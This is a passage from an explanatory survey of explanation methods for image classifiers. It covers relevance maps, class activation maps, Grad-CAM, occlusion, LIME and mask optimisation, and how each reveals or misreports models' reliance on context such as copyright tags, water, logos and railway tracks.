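The table shows each classifier's average precision and where most of the positive relevance fell in the maps. Average precision is high if the images that contain a class rank above those that don't. The descriptions draw on both the 2015 study and the 2019 follow-up by Lapuschkin and colleagues.

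| Class | Fisher precision | Network precision | Fisher relevance | Network relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | Water below the boat | The boat |
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | Copyright tag, hurdles | Horse and rider |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% | Aeroplane and sky | Mostly the aeroplane |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | Wool and grass | Outline of the sheep |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% | | |

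For "boat", the Fisher maps were brightest at the bottom of the picture, where the water usually is, both in individual photographs and on average. Bach and colleagues concluded that the classifier would probably do much worse on boats out of the water. The follow-up includes a shipwreck on land. The network's map showed evidence for "boat" along the outline of the wreck, but the Fisher classifier predicted "aeroplane", with strong evidence against "boat".

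### The horse and the copyright tag

The two classifiers scored within about one percentage point of each other on "horse", but their maps had little in common. For the same photograph, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while nearly all of the Fisher map's relevance lay on a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner. Users of the dataset had apparently overlooked the tag for years. Similar tags appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures, all from the same online image collection.

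A bright corner on a map could be an artefact of the explanation method, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the photographs to check. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher classifier no longer recognised the horse, and the bright corner vanished from its map while the rest stayed the same. The same edit hardly changed the network's score or map. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher classifier correctly did not classify this image as a horse, but it predicted "horse" once they added the tag.

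These edits are stronger evidence than the maps because they change only the suspected cue. The maps helped by showing the researchers which corner to edit.

The accuracy figures concealed the difference because the test photographs contained the tag about as often as the training photographs, so a classifier that ranks tagged pictures highly gets credit for every tagged horse. But a tag in a fifth of the horse pictures cannot produce a precision of 80% by itself. Many of the remaining pictures came from show-jumping events, where the Fisher classifier relied on hurdles and other parts of the setting. (Lapuschkin and colleagues identified these groups by clustering the relevance maps.)

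### Negative relevance on context

Negative relevance marks a region as evidence against the class being scored. For one sheep photograph, the Fisher classifier's relevance map was positive on the grass and negative on a human face. The natural interpretation is that the classifier treats people as evidence against "sheep".

An object may also receive negative relevance because it hides context that the classifier relies on. In boat pictures, Lapuschkin and colleagues found strongly negative relevance on a person standing in front of the water, although people often appear in such pictures. Even boats below the horizon received negative relevance. They attribute this to the person and the boats blocking the water, which was the classifier's main evidence. Trees and parts of the aeroplane itself also received negative relevance for "aeroplane" where they covered the sky.

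A map alone doesn't show whether a person counts against the class or hides something that counts for it. This matters for predicting how the score would change without the person. In the second case, the score should rise if water fills the gap, but it might not if something else does.

The network's maps for the same class had positive relevance on people sitting or working on boats, so the two models gave opposite signs to the same kind of context. Almost a third of the boat pictures are also labeled "person", which could explain why the network learned to treat people as evidence for a boat.

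The choice of rule also affects the negative values. With β = 0, a map that starts from a positive score cannot contain any, even if parts of the scene counted against the class.

### The outside-inside relevance ratio

To compare whole classes, Bach and colleagues defined the ratio

μ = (mean relevance per pixel outside the box) / (mean relevance per pixel inside the box)

A ratio above 1 means that an average pixel outside the bounding box received more relevance than an average pixel inside. The Fisher classifier generally had higher ratios than the network. Its ratio was particularly high for boats and aeroplanes, followed by four indoor classes: chair, dining table, potted plant and sofa. It was low for bicycles, cars and motorbikes, perhaps because all three appear in similar streets, so the street doesn't help to tell them apart.

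The network's ratios were lowest for classes such as aeroplane, bird, sheep and dog. They were higher for chairs, dining tables and sofas. These objects often appear in the same picture, and if a classifier uses one as evidence for another, the ratio counts that evidence as context.

One weakness of the ratio as a measure of reliance on context is that background inside the box counts as object, as it does in the detector study by Lau and colleagues. Bach and colleagues mention aeroplanes photographed during take-off, whose slant leaves a lot of sky inside the box.

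The result also depends on the size of the object, because the ratio compares averages. If all relevance is positive and the ratio is 0.5, the area outside a box that covers 10% of the picture holds 82% of the relevance, even though the ratio suggests a clear focus on the object. If the box covers 60%, the area outside holds 25%.

Negative values cause a further problem. The 2015 formula averages over all pixels, so if positive and negative relevance inside the box nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the ratio becomes very large. The version in Lapuschkin and colleagues avoids this by including only pixels with positive relevance, but this discards all evidence against the class. The ratio also doesn't reflect how many positive pixels there are. If ten pixels outside the box and a thousand inside each have a relevance of 0.1, the ratio is 1, although 99% of the positive relevance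 is inside.

The two models are harder to compare because their relevance maps come from different propagation rules. The Fisher maps spread the relevance of each patch evenly over all its pixels, so relevance from the edge of an object can land outside the object's box. This probably raises the Fisher ratios somewhat, but the tag and shipwreck examples make it unlikely that it explains the whole difference.

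The ratio can also be low when the network relies on a context cue. The network had one of its lowest ratios for "aeroplane", but Lapuschkin and colleagues later found that it had learned to use the borders of the picture. To make the photographs square, the researchers had repeated the pixels at the edges, which often gave aeroplane pictures smooth blue bands at the top and bottom. Every other method they tried lowered the average aeroplane score, and filling the borders with random noise lowered it most.

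### Why the 2015 network looked focused on objects

Bach and colleagues concluded that deep networks classify images using the object and not its context. Their evidence comes from one network, fine-tuned for 20 classes, and the follow-up's findings about padding and people on boats contradict the strong version of the claim.

The two models in the comparison also differed in both type and training history. The network was trained on ImageNet, which has separate classes for several kinds of cat and for horses such as the sorrel, before it was trained on Pascal VOC. The Fisher classifier was trained only on the much smaller Pascal collection, with its tags and hurdles. It also computed separate summaries for different areas of the picture, which made it easy to learn that water belongs at the bottom. Lapuschkin and colleagues mention these differences as likely causes. A deep network trained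 from scratch on the Pascal pictures might also have learned to use the tag.

*The Clever Hans Mirage*, a later survey of spurious correlations in machine learning, describes modern models as sensitive to backgrounds and secondary objects, so it does not support a general rule that deep networks ignore context. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. Researchers call a correct prediction made for the wrong reasons a Clever Hans effect.

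### Relevance in foundation models

Many current classifiers are built on a foundation model, a network that is trained on a large general collection and converts images into lists of numbers for other programs to use. If the foundation model emphasises people or text, every classifier built on it may inherit that emphasis. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such effects in models trained without class labels. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work, reports that the study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

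These models have no class score to pass backwards, so the researchers explained the similarity between two images instead. If Φ(x) and Φ(x′) are the lists for the two images, their similarity is

y = Σₖ Φₖ(x) Φₖ(x′)

An extension called BiLRP computes an ordinary relevance map for every Φₖ in each image and multiplies the two maps. Summing the products over k scores each pair of regions, one from each image, by its joint contribution to the similarity. For example, two pictures of fish might be similar because both show fins or because both show anglers' faces.

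Kauffmann and colleagues examined CLIP and two models that learn by matching altered versions of the same picture, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. CLIP's similarity score for two pictures of garbage trucks relied on a text logo in the corner, while the other two models' scores relied on the trucks. In pictures of people with fish, all three models responded to the people and hardly to the fish, and CLIP responded particularly to faces.

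The researchers then trained simple classifiers on each model's output, for 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They retested the truck classifiers with a logo on every picture, and the fish classifiers only on pictures with people, with the classes rebalanced. The supervised model in the table has the same architecture but learned from class labels.

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, people present |
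|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck results agree well with the maps, since only CLIP lost much accuracy. When the researchers removed the features in an early layer that responded most to text, CLIP's accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%.

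The fish results are harder to interpret. The supervised model also lost 2.0 points, so pictures with people may be harder to classify. CLIP lost only 2.7 points despite its response to faces, while Barlow Twins lost 7.5, possibly because the maps explain similarity, and a classifier trained on CLIP's features can give little weight to those that respond to people.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the effects mainly to how the models learn. Text and faces help CLIP match pictures with captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of a picture, and a person in the centre is often enough to match them.

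One medical example used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. A classifier built on it detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. All the positive images came from one collection, while most of the negative ones came from another. The classifier misclassified 10 of the 25 negative test images (40%) from the same collection as the positives. BiLRP attributed the similarity between positive X-rays to written annotations on them. The annotations are a plausible cause of the errors, although the two collections probably differed in other ways too, and the sample is small.

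Relevance maps have also revealed reliance on context in anomaly detection, where a model learns what normal products look like and flags deviations. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared maps with hand-drawn outlines of the defects and found that every model it tested sometimes relied on the wrong evidence. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector whose relevance lay largely on the defects but partly on fine background detail. When they resized the images with a smoother method, that detail disappeared and the proportion of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%.

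There is less evidence for transformers. The rules above assume fixed weights between units, but a transformer's attention layers compute some of their weights from the image, so relevance propagation needs additional rules. Kauffmann and colleagues note that such extensions exist, but their experiments with CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins all used ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The results don't establish that the transformer versions of CLIP respond to logos and faces to the same degree.

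## Class activation maps and where their evidence comes from

Relevance propagation traces a class score back to the pixels, whereas a class activation map stops at the last layer that still has a spatial layout. At that layer, a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has typically shrunk to a grid of 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 cells. The map is coarse, but for many networks it needs no propagation rule or baseline image, and the average of its values is exactly the class score.

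### From an average to a map

In many classifiers, the pooling step before the last layer is global average pooling, which takes the average of each feature's grid of values. Write fₖ(i) for the value of feature k in cell i, N for the number of cells, wₖ for the class's weight on feature k and b for a constant. The class score is then

S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/N) Σᵢ fₖ(i) + b

Averaging and weighting are both linear, so their order makes no difference:

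S = (1/N) Σᵢ [Σₖ wₖ fₖ(i) + b]

The expression in brackets is the score that the last layer would give to cell i alone. The class score is therefore the average of the cell scores, and the class activation map displays those scores. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced the map in nearly this form in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, but they used sums instead of averages and set b to zero.

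Suppose a photograph shows a skateboarder on a seafront, and the last layer has a 2 × 2 grid with three features. The weights for "skateboard" are 4 for board, 3 for person and −6 for water.

| Cell | Board | Person | Water | Cell score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (rider) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Top right (sea) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −6 |
| Bottom left (board) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Bottom right (board) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
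| Average | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 |

The network pools first and computes 4 × 1.25 + 3 × 0.5 − 6 × 0.25 = 5, which is also the average of the last column. The context share of this map is 0%, even though both context cells affected the score, because the rider raised it by 1.5 and the sea lowered it by 1.5.

Zhou and colleagues drew boxes around the brightest parts of their maps and entered them in an object-localisation contest. Their error rate was 37.1%, against 46.4% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. The maps also changed sensibly with the class. For "brushing teeth", they highlighted the toothbrush and not the person holding it.

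Because the class score is an average over cells, the right class can score highest in the cells an object covers and still not be the classifier's prediction. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, tested this on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. ResNet-50 classified 7.2% of the pictures correctly, but the right class came first in at least one cell in 38.9%. With 49 cells, the right class has many chances to come first, which accounts for some of the gap. The rest presumably comes from objects whose high scores were outweighed when averaged with the scores of their surroundings.

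### Grad-CAM

The pooling identity requires a linear last layer directly after the average. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the map to other convolutional networks by replacing the weights with average gradients:

αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂S/∂fₖ(i)

map(i) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ fₖ(i))

In a network with average pooling and a linear last layer, every derivative ∂S/∂fₖ(i) equals wₖ/N, so Grad-CAM gives the ordinary class activation map divided by N, with the constant left out and negative values set to zero. For the seafront photograph, the four cells become 1.5, 0, 3 and 2. Because the sea's negative value is now zero, the total rises from 5 to 6.5 and the context share from 0% to 23%.

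Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because the cells that have them probably belong to other classes in the picture. Without this step, their localisation error rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Discarding them makes sense when the aim is to find the object, but someone studying context would want to know that the sea lowered the score for "skateboard". They also describe a map that reverses the sign of the gradients and so keeps only the regions that lower the score. For the seafront photograph, it would show the sea alone, with a value of 1.5, so the two maps together would show both the positive and the negative evidence.

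Grad-CAM has helped expose spurious cues. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. Men appeared in 78% of the doctor pictures and women in 93% of the nurse pictures. The network reached only 82% accuracy on test pictures, and its maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%, and the maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves instead. The improvement supports the diagnosis that the first network relied on gender cues, although counting the men and women in the training pictures would have suggested the same remedy.

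Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well the maps predict the effect of removing part of a picture. They covered patches of 2,510 photographs and compared the changes in the classifier's score with the maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for class activation maps, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Grad-CAM did better than the other methods tested, but the agreement is weak.

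### One weight for a whole feature

Grad-CAM gives each feature a single weight for the entire grid, so its map can be misleading if later layers treat the cells differently. Suppose a network uses its person feature only in the top half of the picture. The gradient is positive in the top half and zero in the bottom half, so its average is positive. Grad-CAM multiplies the person feature in every cell by this average, so the map highlights a person at the bottom even though the network doesn't use the feature there.

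In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested Grad-CAM on a network in which an area at the bottom of the picture could not affect any score. The network's last convolutional layer had a 14 × 14 grid, and they permanently set all the weights leading out of the bottom nine rows to zero. The network still learned to classify ImageNet photographs, with the right class among its top five answers 87.0% of the time. Grad-CAM highlighted parts of the area that could not affect the scores.

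They also proved a related result for a simple network with random weights. If it has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image patch is not blank, including in the half of the image that the network does not use. Several later variants of Grad-CAM also use a single weight for each feature map, though HiResCAM weights each cell separately. Networks that go straight from average pooling to a linear layer avoid the problem because they use each feature the same way at every position.

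### Location and source

An accurate map of cell scores can still mislead, because a cell's features also draw on parts of the photograph outside the area beneath it. Each convolutional layer combines a cell with its neighbours, so after many layers the cell responds to a wide area called its receptive field. The receptive fields of neighbouring cells overlap.

In the masked network, the nine blocked rows make up 64% of the grid, but the strip of the photograph with no influence on the output was only 54 pixels high, or 24% of the picture. The remaining five rows, at the top, used information from pixels far below them. Vision transformers can spread information even more widely because their attention layers let distant patches exchange it.

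A class activation map therefore shows where the evidence is at the end of the network, which may differ from where it was in the photograph. In an extreme case, the layers of the seafront classifier might mix the cells so thoroughly that each one held the averages from the bottom row of the table. Every cell would then score 5. The class score would still be 5, but the context share would be 50%, only because half of the cells lie over context.

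A cell over the board may also contain evidence about the rider, so a highlight confined to the board does not rule out that the classifier relied on the rider. Similarly, a "skateboard" map that is bright on the rider, like some in the study by Singh and colleagues, may partly reflect the board under the rider's feet.

### What happens when the object is covered

Karjauv measured how much the background cells depend on the object, using five classifiers trained on ImageNet that all end in a 7 × 7 grid with average pooling. ImageNet provides boxes around the labelled objects. Karjauv counted every cell that a box touched as foreground and the rest as background. The last layer then classified each cell separately, first in the original photograph and then with everything inside the boxes covered.

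The table shows how often the true class ranked first among 1,000 classes in at least one background cell. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Type | Original image | Object covered | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 34.5% | 28.7% | 5.8 |
| EfficientNet | Convolutional | 55.3% | 24.6% | 30.7 |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 55.2% | 34.7% | 20.5 |
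| Swin | Transformer | 89.2% | 35.8% | 53.4 |
| MaxViT | Convolution and attention | 90.3% | 37.9% | 52.4 |

For Swin, the true class appeared over the background in 89.2% of images when the object was visible, but in only 35.8% when it was hidden. In at least 53.4% of images, then, it appeared there only while the object was visible. Because the visible background was the same in both versions, most of the apparent reliance on context was probably evidence that had leaked from the object.

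The remaining 35.8% is evidence that the surroundings alone can be enough to identify the class. Chance explains little of it, because ImageNet has the same number of test photographs for every class, so 48 background cells with labels unrelated to the picture would include the correct label less than 5% of the time.

Ordinary maps would distort the comparison of the two models. Swin placed the true class in the background 2.6 times as often as ResNet-50 when the object was visible, but only 1.2 times as often when it was covered.

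Karjauv plausibly attributes the large drops to attention, which passes object information to the background cells. In the same paper, however, Karjauv also trained a smaller convolutional network, ResNet-18, and a small transformer from scratch, and both reached an accuracy of about 70%. The figure fell from 60.8% to 14.9% for the convolutional network and from 71.9% to 22.1% for the transformer. These drops of 45.9 and 49.8 points are too similar for attention to be the whole explanation. Differences in training may matter as much as the type of network.

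Karjauv also covered everything outside the boxes to test whether the predictions of cells over the object depended on the background, and they mostly did not. The proportion of foreground cells whose top class was the true class went from 75.2% to 76.0% for Swin and from 33.7% to 33.5% for ResNet-50. However, this test records only the top class, so it would not detect a background that raised the score of a class already ranked first.

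The figures for background cells have the same limitation. An image counts if even one cell qualifies, and one cell in 49 may hardly affect the average. A rate of 35.8% measures how often context alone suggested the class somewhere in the grid, not how much of the class score came from context.

### Basketballs, bearskins and spider webs

For a few classes, the models almost always predicted the true class from some part of the background, even with the object covered. In basketball pictures with the ball covered, the true class ranked first in at least one background cell 96% of the time for Swin and 98% for MaxViT. Karjauv found on inspection that these cells often lay over players and the court. The figures were the same for "bearskin", the tall fur hat of ceremonial guards, where military uniforms seemed to be the cue. An ordinary vision transformer reached 96% for basketball and 95.9%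 for volleyball.

These results show that, in some part of the picture, players or uniforms were enough to produce the label, but not that the network ignored the ball when it was visible. The basketball and bearskin results come only from models with attention, and Karjauv lists neither class among the extreme cases for ResNet-50.

Covering an object can itself change the prediction, which makes the rates harder to interpret. In ResNet-50, some classes appeared in the background more often once the object was covered. The rate rose from 33.3% to 71.8% for the jacamar, a tropical bird, and from 33.3% to 66.7% for the garden spider. Perhaps foliage or a web suggests the animal, but the visible animal normally suppresses this association.

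Karjauv examined one garden spider picture more closely. In the original, ResNet-50 labelled the cells over the web "spider web" and those over the animal "garden spider". Covering the spider changed several web cells to "garden spider". Karjauv then used an image generator to remove the spider and fill in the web, and ResNet-50 labelled the web cells "spider web". Putting the same cover on this spiderless picture changed some web cells to "garden spider" again. Changing the colour of the cover made no difference.

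So in this picture the patch caused the switch, which neither the web alone nor the loss of the spider can explain. Perhaps the network responds to any compact shape in the middle of a web as it would to a spider, though Karjauv does not determine the cause. This is only one image, but it means an unknown part of ResNet-50's 28.7% may come from the covering rather than from context. The average drop of 5.8 points is also a net figure, reduced by increases such as the jacamar's, so ResNet-50 may leak more object evidence into the background than the table indicates.

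### Trains and railway tracks

The difference between an object and its usual surroundings matters in weakly supervised segmentation, where a network learns to outline objects from image labels alone. Training often starts with class activation maps as a rough guess at the outlines. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM in this way, one of the failed segmentations included people's faces but left out their clothes, possibly because faces are the most distinctive part of a person.

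The opposite error can occur with trains. If nearly every photograph labelled "train" also contains rails, training on those labels does little to teach the network to separate the two. A map for "train" can then extend over the rails, which makes it a poor outline of the train even though it may accurately reflect what the classifier uses. A segmentation network that learns from this map will treat the rails as part of the train.

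*Concept Regions Matter* provides the evidence that CLIP associates railway tracks with trains. The researchers took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image generator to place every object in 20 settings, including a railway track. CLIP's most frequent answers for the railway pictures were locomotive, bullet train and freight car. Only one of the 33 classes, electric locomotive, was a train, so correct answers cannot account for this result.

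That makes the railway finding more convincing than some others from the same analysis. "Arabian camel" was a common answer for deserts, but it was one of the 33 classes, so some of those answers were right. The same is true of the water ouzel answers for rocky shores. However, an image generator asked for a railway track may sometimes draw a train on it, which weakens the railway result. The study reports the most common answers but not how often they occurred.

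This tally comes from CLIP's predictions and not from maps. To see which regions drove a single prediction, the study developed its own method, because the transformer versions of CLIP it examined do not simply average their cells. They collect information about the image in an extra element called the class token. The method has four steps:

1. Group the image patches into clusters with similar features, for example seven.
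2. Choose one cluster and block attention to its patches in every layer.
3. Measure how much the similarity between the image and the class name falls.
4. Repeat for each cluster, then divide each fall by the total of all the falls to get the cluster's importance.

Blocking attention from the first layer onwards stops a patch from passing its content to the others, which prevents much of the leakage that affects class activation maps. If the rails are blocked, information about them cannot reach the class token through a neighbouring patch of gravel. The clusters still depend on features that have already mixed information across patches, so their boundaries may not match those of the objects.

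The cluster method also did better than Grad-CAM when the researchers replaced the highest-ranked pixels with noise and tracked CLIP's accuracy. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.18 for the cluster method and 0.34 for Grad-CAM. A lower value means the map was better at identifying the pixels that CLIP's accuracy depended on.

In one example, CLIP recognised an elephant on a railway track when it was large in the image, and the map highlighted the animal. In a version with a smaller elephant and more of the surroundings, the map highlighted the background and CLIP answered "freight car".

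The study then used the maps to sort CLIP's mistakes by whether the highlight for the wrong answer overlapped more with the object or with the background. Background errors made up 9.1% of the mistakes on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 15.6% on those with edited backgrounds and 33.9% when the objects were also smaller. Across 18 versions of CLIP and related models, the figure for small objects ranged from 28.4% to 50.7%. The measure itself could explain some of this increase, because a smaller object leaves more background for a highlight to fall on. On ordinary photographs, far more of the mistakes (46.6%) were confusions between similar-looking classes, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang, with the highlight on the animal.

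Karjauv also tested CLIP by training a linear layer on its features to recognise the 80 kinds of object in COCO. With the object covered, the transformer version still predicted its class in at least one background cell in 73.3% of images, compared with 88.8% when the object was visible. The rate with the object covered is about twice Swin's on ImageNet, but the two are not comparable. With only 80 classes and 196 cells, any of which could give a match, chance alone would produce many more matches.

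## Covering, replacing and removing parts of the scene

Karjauv separated the object's evidence from the background's by covering the object and running the network again. A family of explanation methods similarly changes part of the photograph, records the new class score and attributes the difference to the part that changed. Most of these methods need only the classifier's output, so they also work on models whose weights and gradients are unavailable.

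### A sliding patch

The simplest version is occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, to test whether a network recognises the object itself or relies on its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". They concluded that the network does locate objects, although the published evidence is three photographs.

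Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, write the covered image as

x̄ = (1 − m) × x + m × f

where the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and f is the fill, in this case plain grey. The patch's attribution is the drop in the classifier's output from x to x̄. Their patch was 29 pixels wide and moved 3 pixels at a time across a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. That makes 4,356 positions, each of which needs its own run of the network.

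In the toy classifier, removing the person lowers the score from 5 to 4, removing the board lowers it from 5 to 3, and removing both lowers it to 0. The two separate drops add up to 3, which leaves 2 points unassigned because the cues overlap, and either one can supply those points when the other is missing.

These drops in score equal the gradients from earlier only because the toy score is linear in each input. With the sigmoid, removing the person lowers the probability of "skateboard" by 0.011, removing the board lowers it by 0.041, and removing both lowers it by 0.493. Almost 90% of that last drop appears only when both are removed, so someone looking at the occlusion map might think that neither matters much.

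Occlusion can also miss a single cue when each patch covers only part of it, because the visible remainder can be enough for the classifier. *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive article from Google's PAIR research group, features a classifier that learned to recognise cats by a watermark in the corner of the picture. Covering the corner with a large box changed the answer to "dog". On a finer grid, the occlusion map no longer highlighted the corner, because each small box left most of the watermark visible. The patch therefore has to be about as large as the cue, so its size is hard to choose when the cue is still unknown.

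### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, hides many regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it for any kind of classifier, and their best-known example is one that told huskies from wolves by the snow. For images, the procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
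2. Make many copies of the photograph, each with a random set of superpixels greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the list of visible superpixels, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

Agarwal and Nguyen used 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies, which they give as the defaults. Write zⱼₖ = 1 if superpixel k is visible in copy j and 0 if it is hidden, and πⱼ for the weight of the copy. The fit chooses the numbers a to minimise

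Σⱼ πⱼ × (Sⱼ − a₀ − Σₖ aₖzⱼₖ)²

and aₖ is the attribution of superpixel k. An additional penalty usually pushes small attributions to exactly zero, so that the map highlights only a few regions.

With the board and the person as the two superpixels, the toy classifier's photograph has only four possible copies. If all four have the same weight, the best fit gives the board 3 and the person 2, with a constant of 0.5. Integrated gradients gave the same values for the board and the person when starting from an empty image. The linear model predicts 5.5 for the full photograph instead of 5, because no linear model can reproduce the overlap.

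The attributions depend on the copies' weights. If each hidden superpixel divides a copy's weight by four, the attributions become 2.4 and 1.4, and the person's share of the total falls from 40% to 37%. As the weight concentrates on the copies closest to the original, the attributions approach 2 and 1, as in occlusion, and the person's share approaches 33%.

LIME's results also depend on how the image is divided into superpixels, which LIME does with the Quick-Shift algorithm by default. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) describes this step as crucial, because LIME can only hide or show a superpixel as a whole. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), which studies document images, makes the same point mathematically, since the regression uses only the list of visible segments and not the pixels. If one superpixel contains both the deck of the skateboard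 and the rider's shoes, it gets a single number, and no later calculation can divide that number between object and context. Using the object mask as one of the segments would avoid this problem.

### Searching for the smallest mask

A third approach lets an optimiser choose the region. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, described two versions. The deletion game looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse, and the preservation game looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high on its own:

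- Deletion minimises λ × (area removed) + (score without that area).
- Preservation minimises λ × (area kept) − (score with only that area).

The constant λ controls how strongly the method penalizes area. The search follows the gradient of the score with respect to the mask, so it needs access to the network's internals, unlike occlusion and LIME.

Suppose that the board covers one unit of area in the toy photograph and the person covers four. Whether the person appears in the explanation then depends on the target score. The smallest region that preserves a score of 4 is the board alone, which suggests that the person is irrelevant, but preserving the full score of 5 requires both. In the deletion game, removing the board is enough to lower the score to 3, but lowering it further requires removing the person as well.

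*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that deletion masks are generally smaller than preservation masks, because destroying the evidence for a class takes fewer pixels than maintaining it. Redundant cues can make the deletion mask larger instead. In the toy photograph, keeping only the board preserves 4 of the 5 points, but removing most of the score requires deleting both cues. A deletion mask that extends from the object into its surroundings may therefore indicate that either alone would have been enough.

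The weight λ is hard to choose because it trades the mask's area against the classifier's score. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removes λ by fixing the area. For each area, the method finds the mask that gives the highest score, then reports the smallest mask that reaches an explicit target score, which the user still has to choose.

Optimisation can also easily produce masks that exploit quirks of the network instead of removing evidence. Fong and Vedaldi's method guards against this by learning a coarse mask of 28 × 28 values, penalising rough edges and shifting the image by a few pixels during the search. Agarwal and Nguyen found that the results were still sensitive to these settings.

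### What to put in the gap

Every method so far needs a fill, and the choice of fill changes what the method measures. A black or grey fill tests how the classifier responds to a photograph with a hole in it, and the outline of the hole may still look like a person. Blur removes fine detail but keeps rough colours and shapes. An inpainter, a generative model that completes missing parts of an image, fills the gap with content that is plausible given the rest of the photograph. The drop in score then measures what the region added beyond what could be predicted from the rest.

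Agarwal and Nguyen compared the fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. They replaced the whole bird and checked how often a classifier still predicted the right class.

| Fill | What is left of the bird | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 92.3% |
| Blur | Rough colour and shape | 26.4% |
| Grey | Outline | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | Ideally nothing | 8.9% |
| Random noise | Outline | 4.4% |

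They concluded that inpainting removes the bird's features more effectively than blur or grey. The evidence is strong for blur, since the probability of the correct class still averaged 0.32 across 2,000 images when they blurred the entire photographs. The other differences are harder to interpret. An accuracy of 8.9% is far above chance with 1,000 possible classes, and some of it probably comes from backgrounds that suggest the species. Noise scored lowest although it left the outline visible, perhaps because it disrupts the network in other ways.

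That kind of disruption can distort measurements of context. In one of their examples, a grey patch over part of a freight car lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. When they greyed out pieces of the background and left the car visible, the probability fell to 0.003. The larger drop may exaggerate the background's importance relative to the car, because a freight car surrounded by grey fragments is unlike any training photograph. Filling the same pieces with an inpainter reduced the probability less.

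Inpainters introduce their own errors. When Agarwal and Nguyen used an inpainter to restore the background from the bird alone, as the preservation game requires, it painted feathers and beaks into the surroundings. A classifier could then keep a high score because the new background contained bits of bird, and the test would understate the classifier's reliance on the original background. The inpainter was trained to fill gaps inside a scene, and its results looked realistic when Agarwal and Nguyen removed only the bird.

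Inpainting can also add evidence to the scene. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) warn in *Noise or Signal* that an inpainter may have learned to complete a damaged flower by adding an insect. In COCO, 98.5% of skateboard pictures include a person, so an inpainter that reproduced those statistics perfectly would tend to replace an erased rider with a new one. The measured effect of removing the rider would then shrink towards zero, however much the classifier relied on riders.

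### Context needed inside one area

Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, adapted the preservation game to ask about context directly. They worked with segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. Their method keeps the object, replaces everything else with a constant colour, and searches for the smallest piece of context that restores the original prediction inside the object's area. It minimises

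λ × (context restored) + (average shortfall inside the area)

where the shortfall of a pixel is the amount by which its class score lies below the original, or 0 if it is higher. If the object is enough by itself, the map is empty.

In the toy classifier, the search would start with the board alone, which scores 4, and adding the person would supply the missing point. Because the method counts only shortfalls, it cannot reveal context that lowers a score. For example, the search would leave out water that counts against "skateboard", because adding it would never help restore the prediction.

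To test the method, the researchers made small images of handwritten digits on backgrounds whose upper and lower halves had different textures. In the biased training sets, one digit always appeared with a particular texture in one half. Networks trained on these sets did worse on that digit once the textures were random, which confirmed that they had learned to use the texture. Grid saliency placed more than 90% of its context attribution in the correct half. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients placed close to 50% there, no better than guessing. Integrated gradients also gave high values for digits that had not been paired with a texture.

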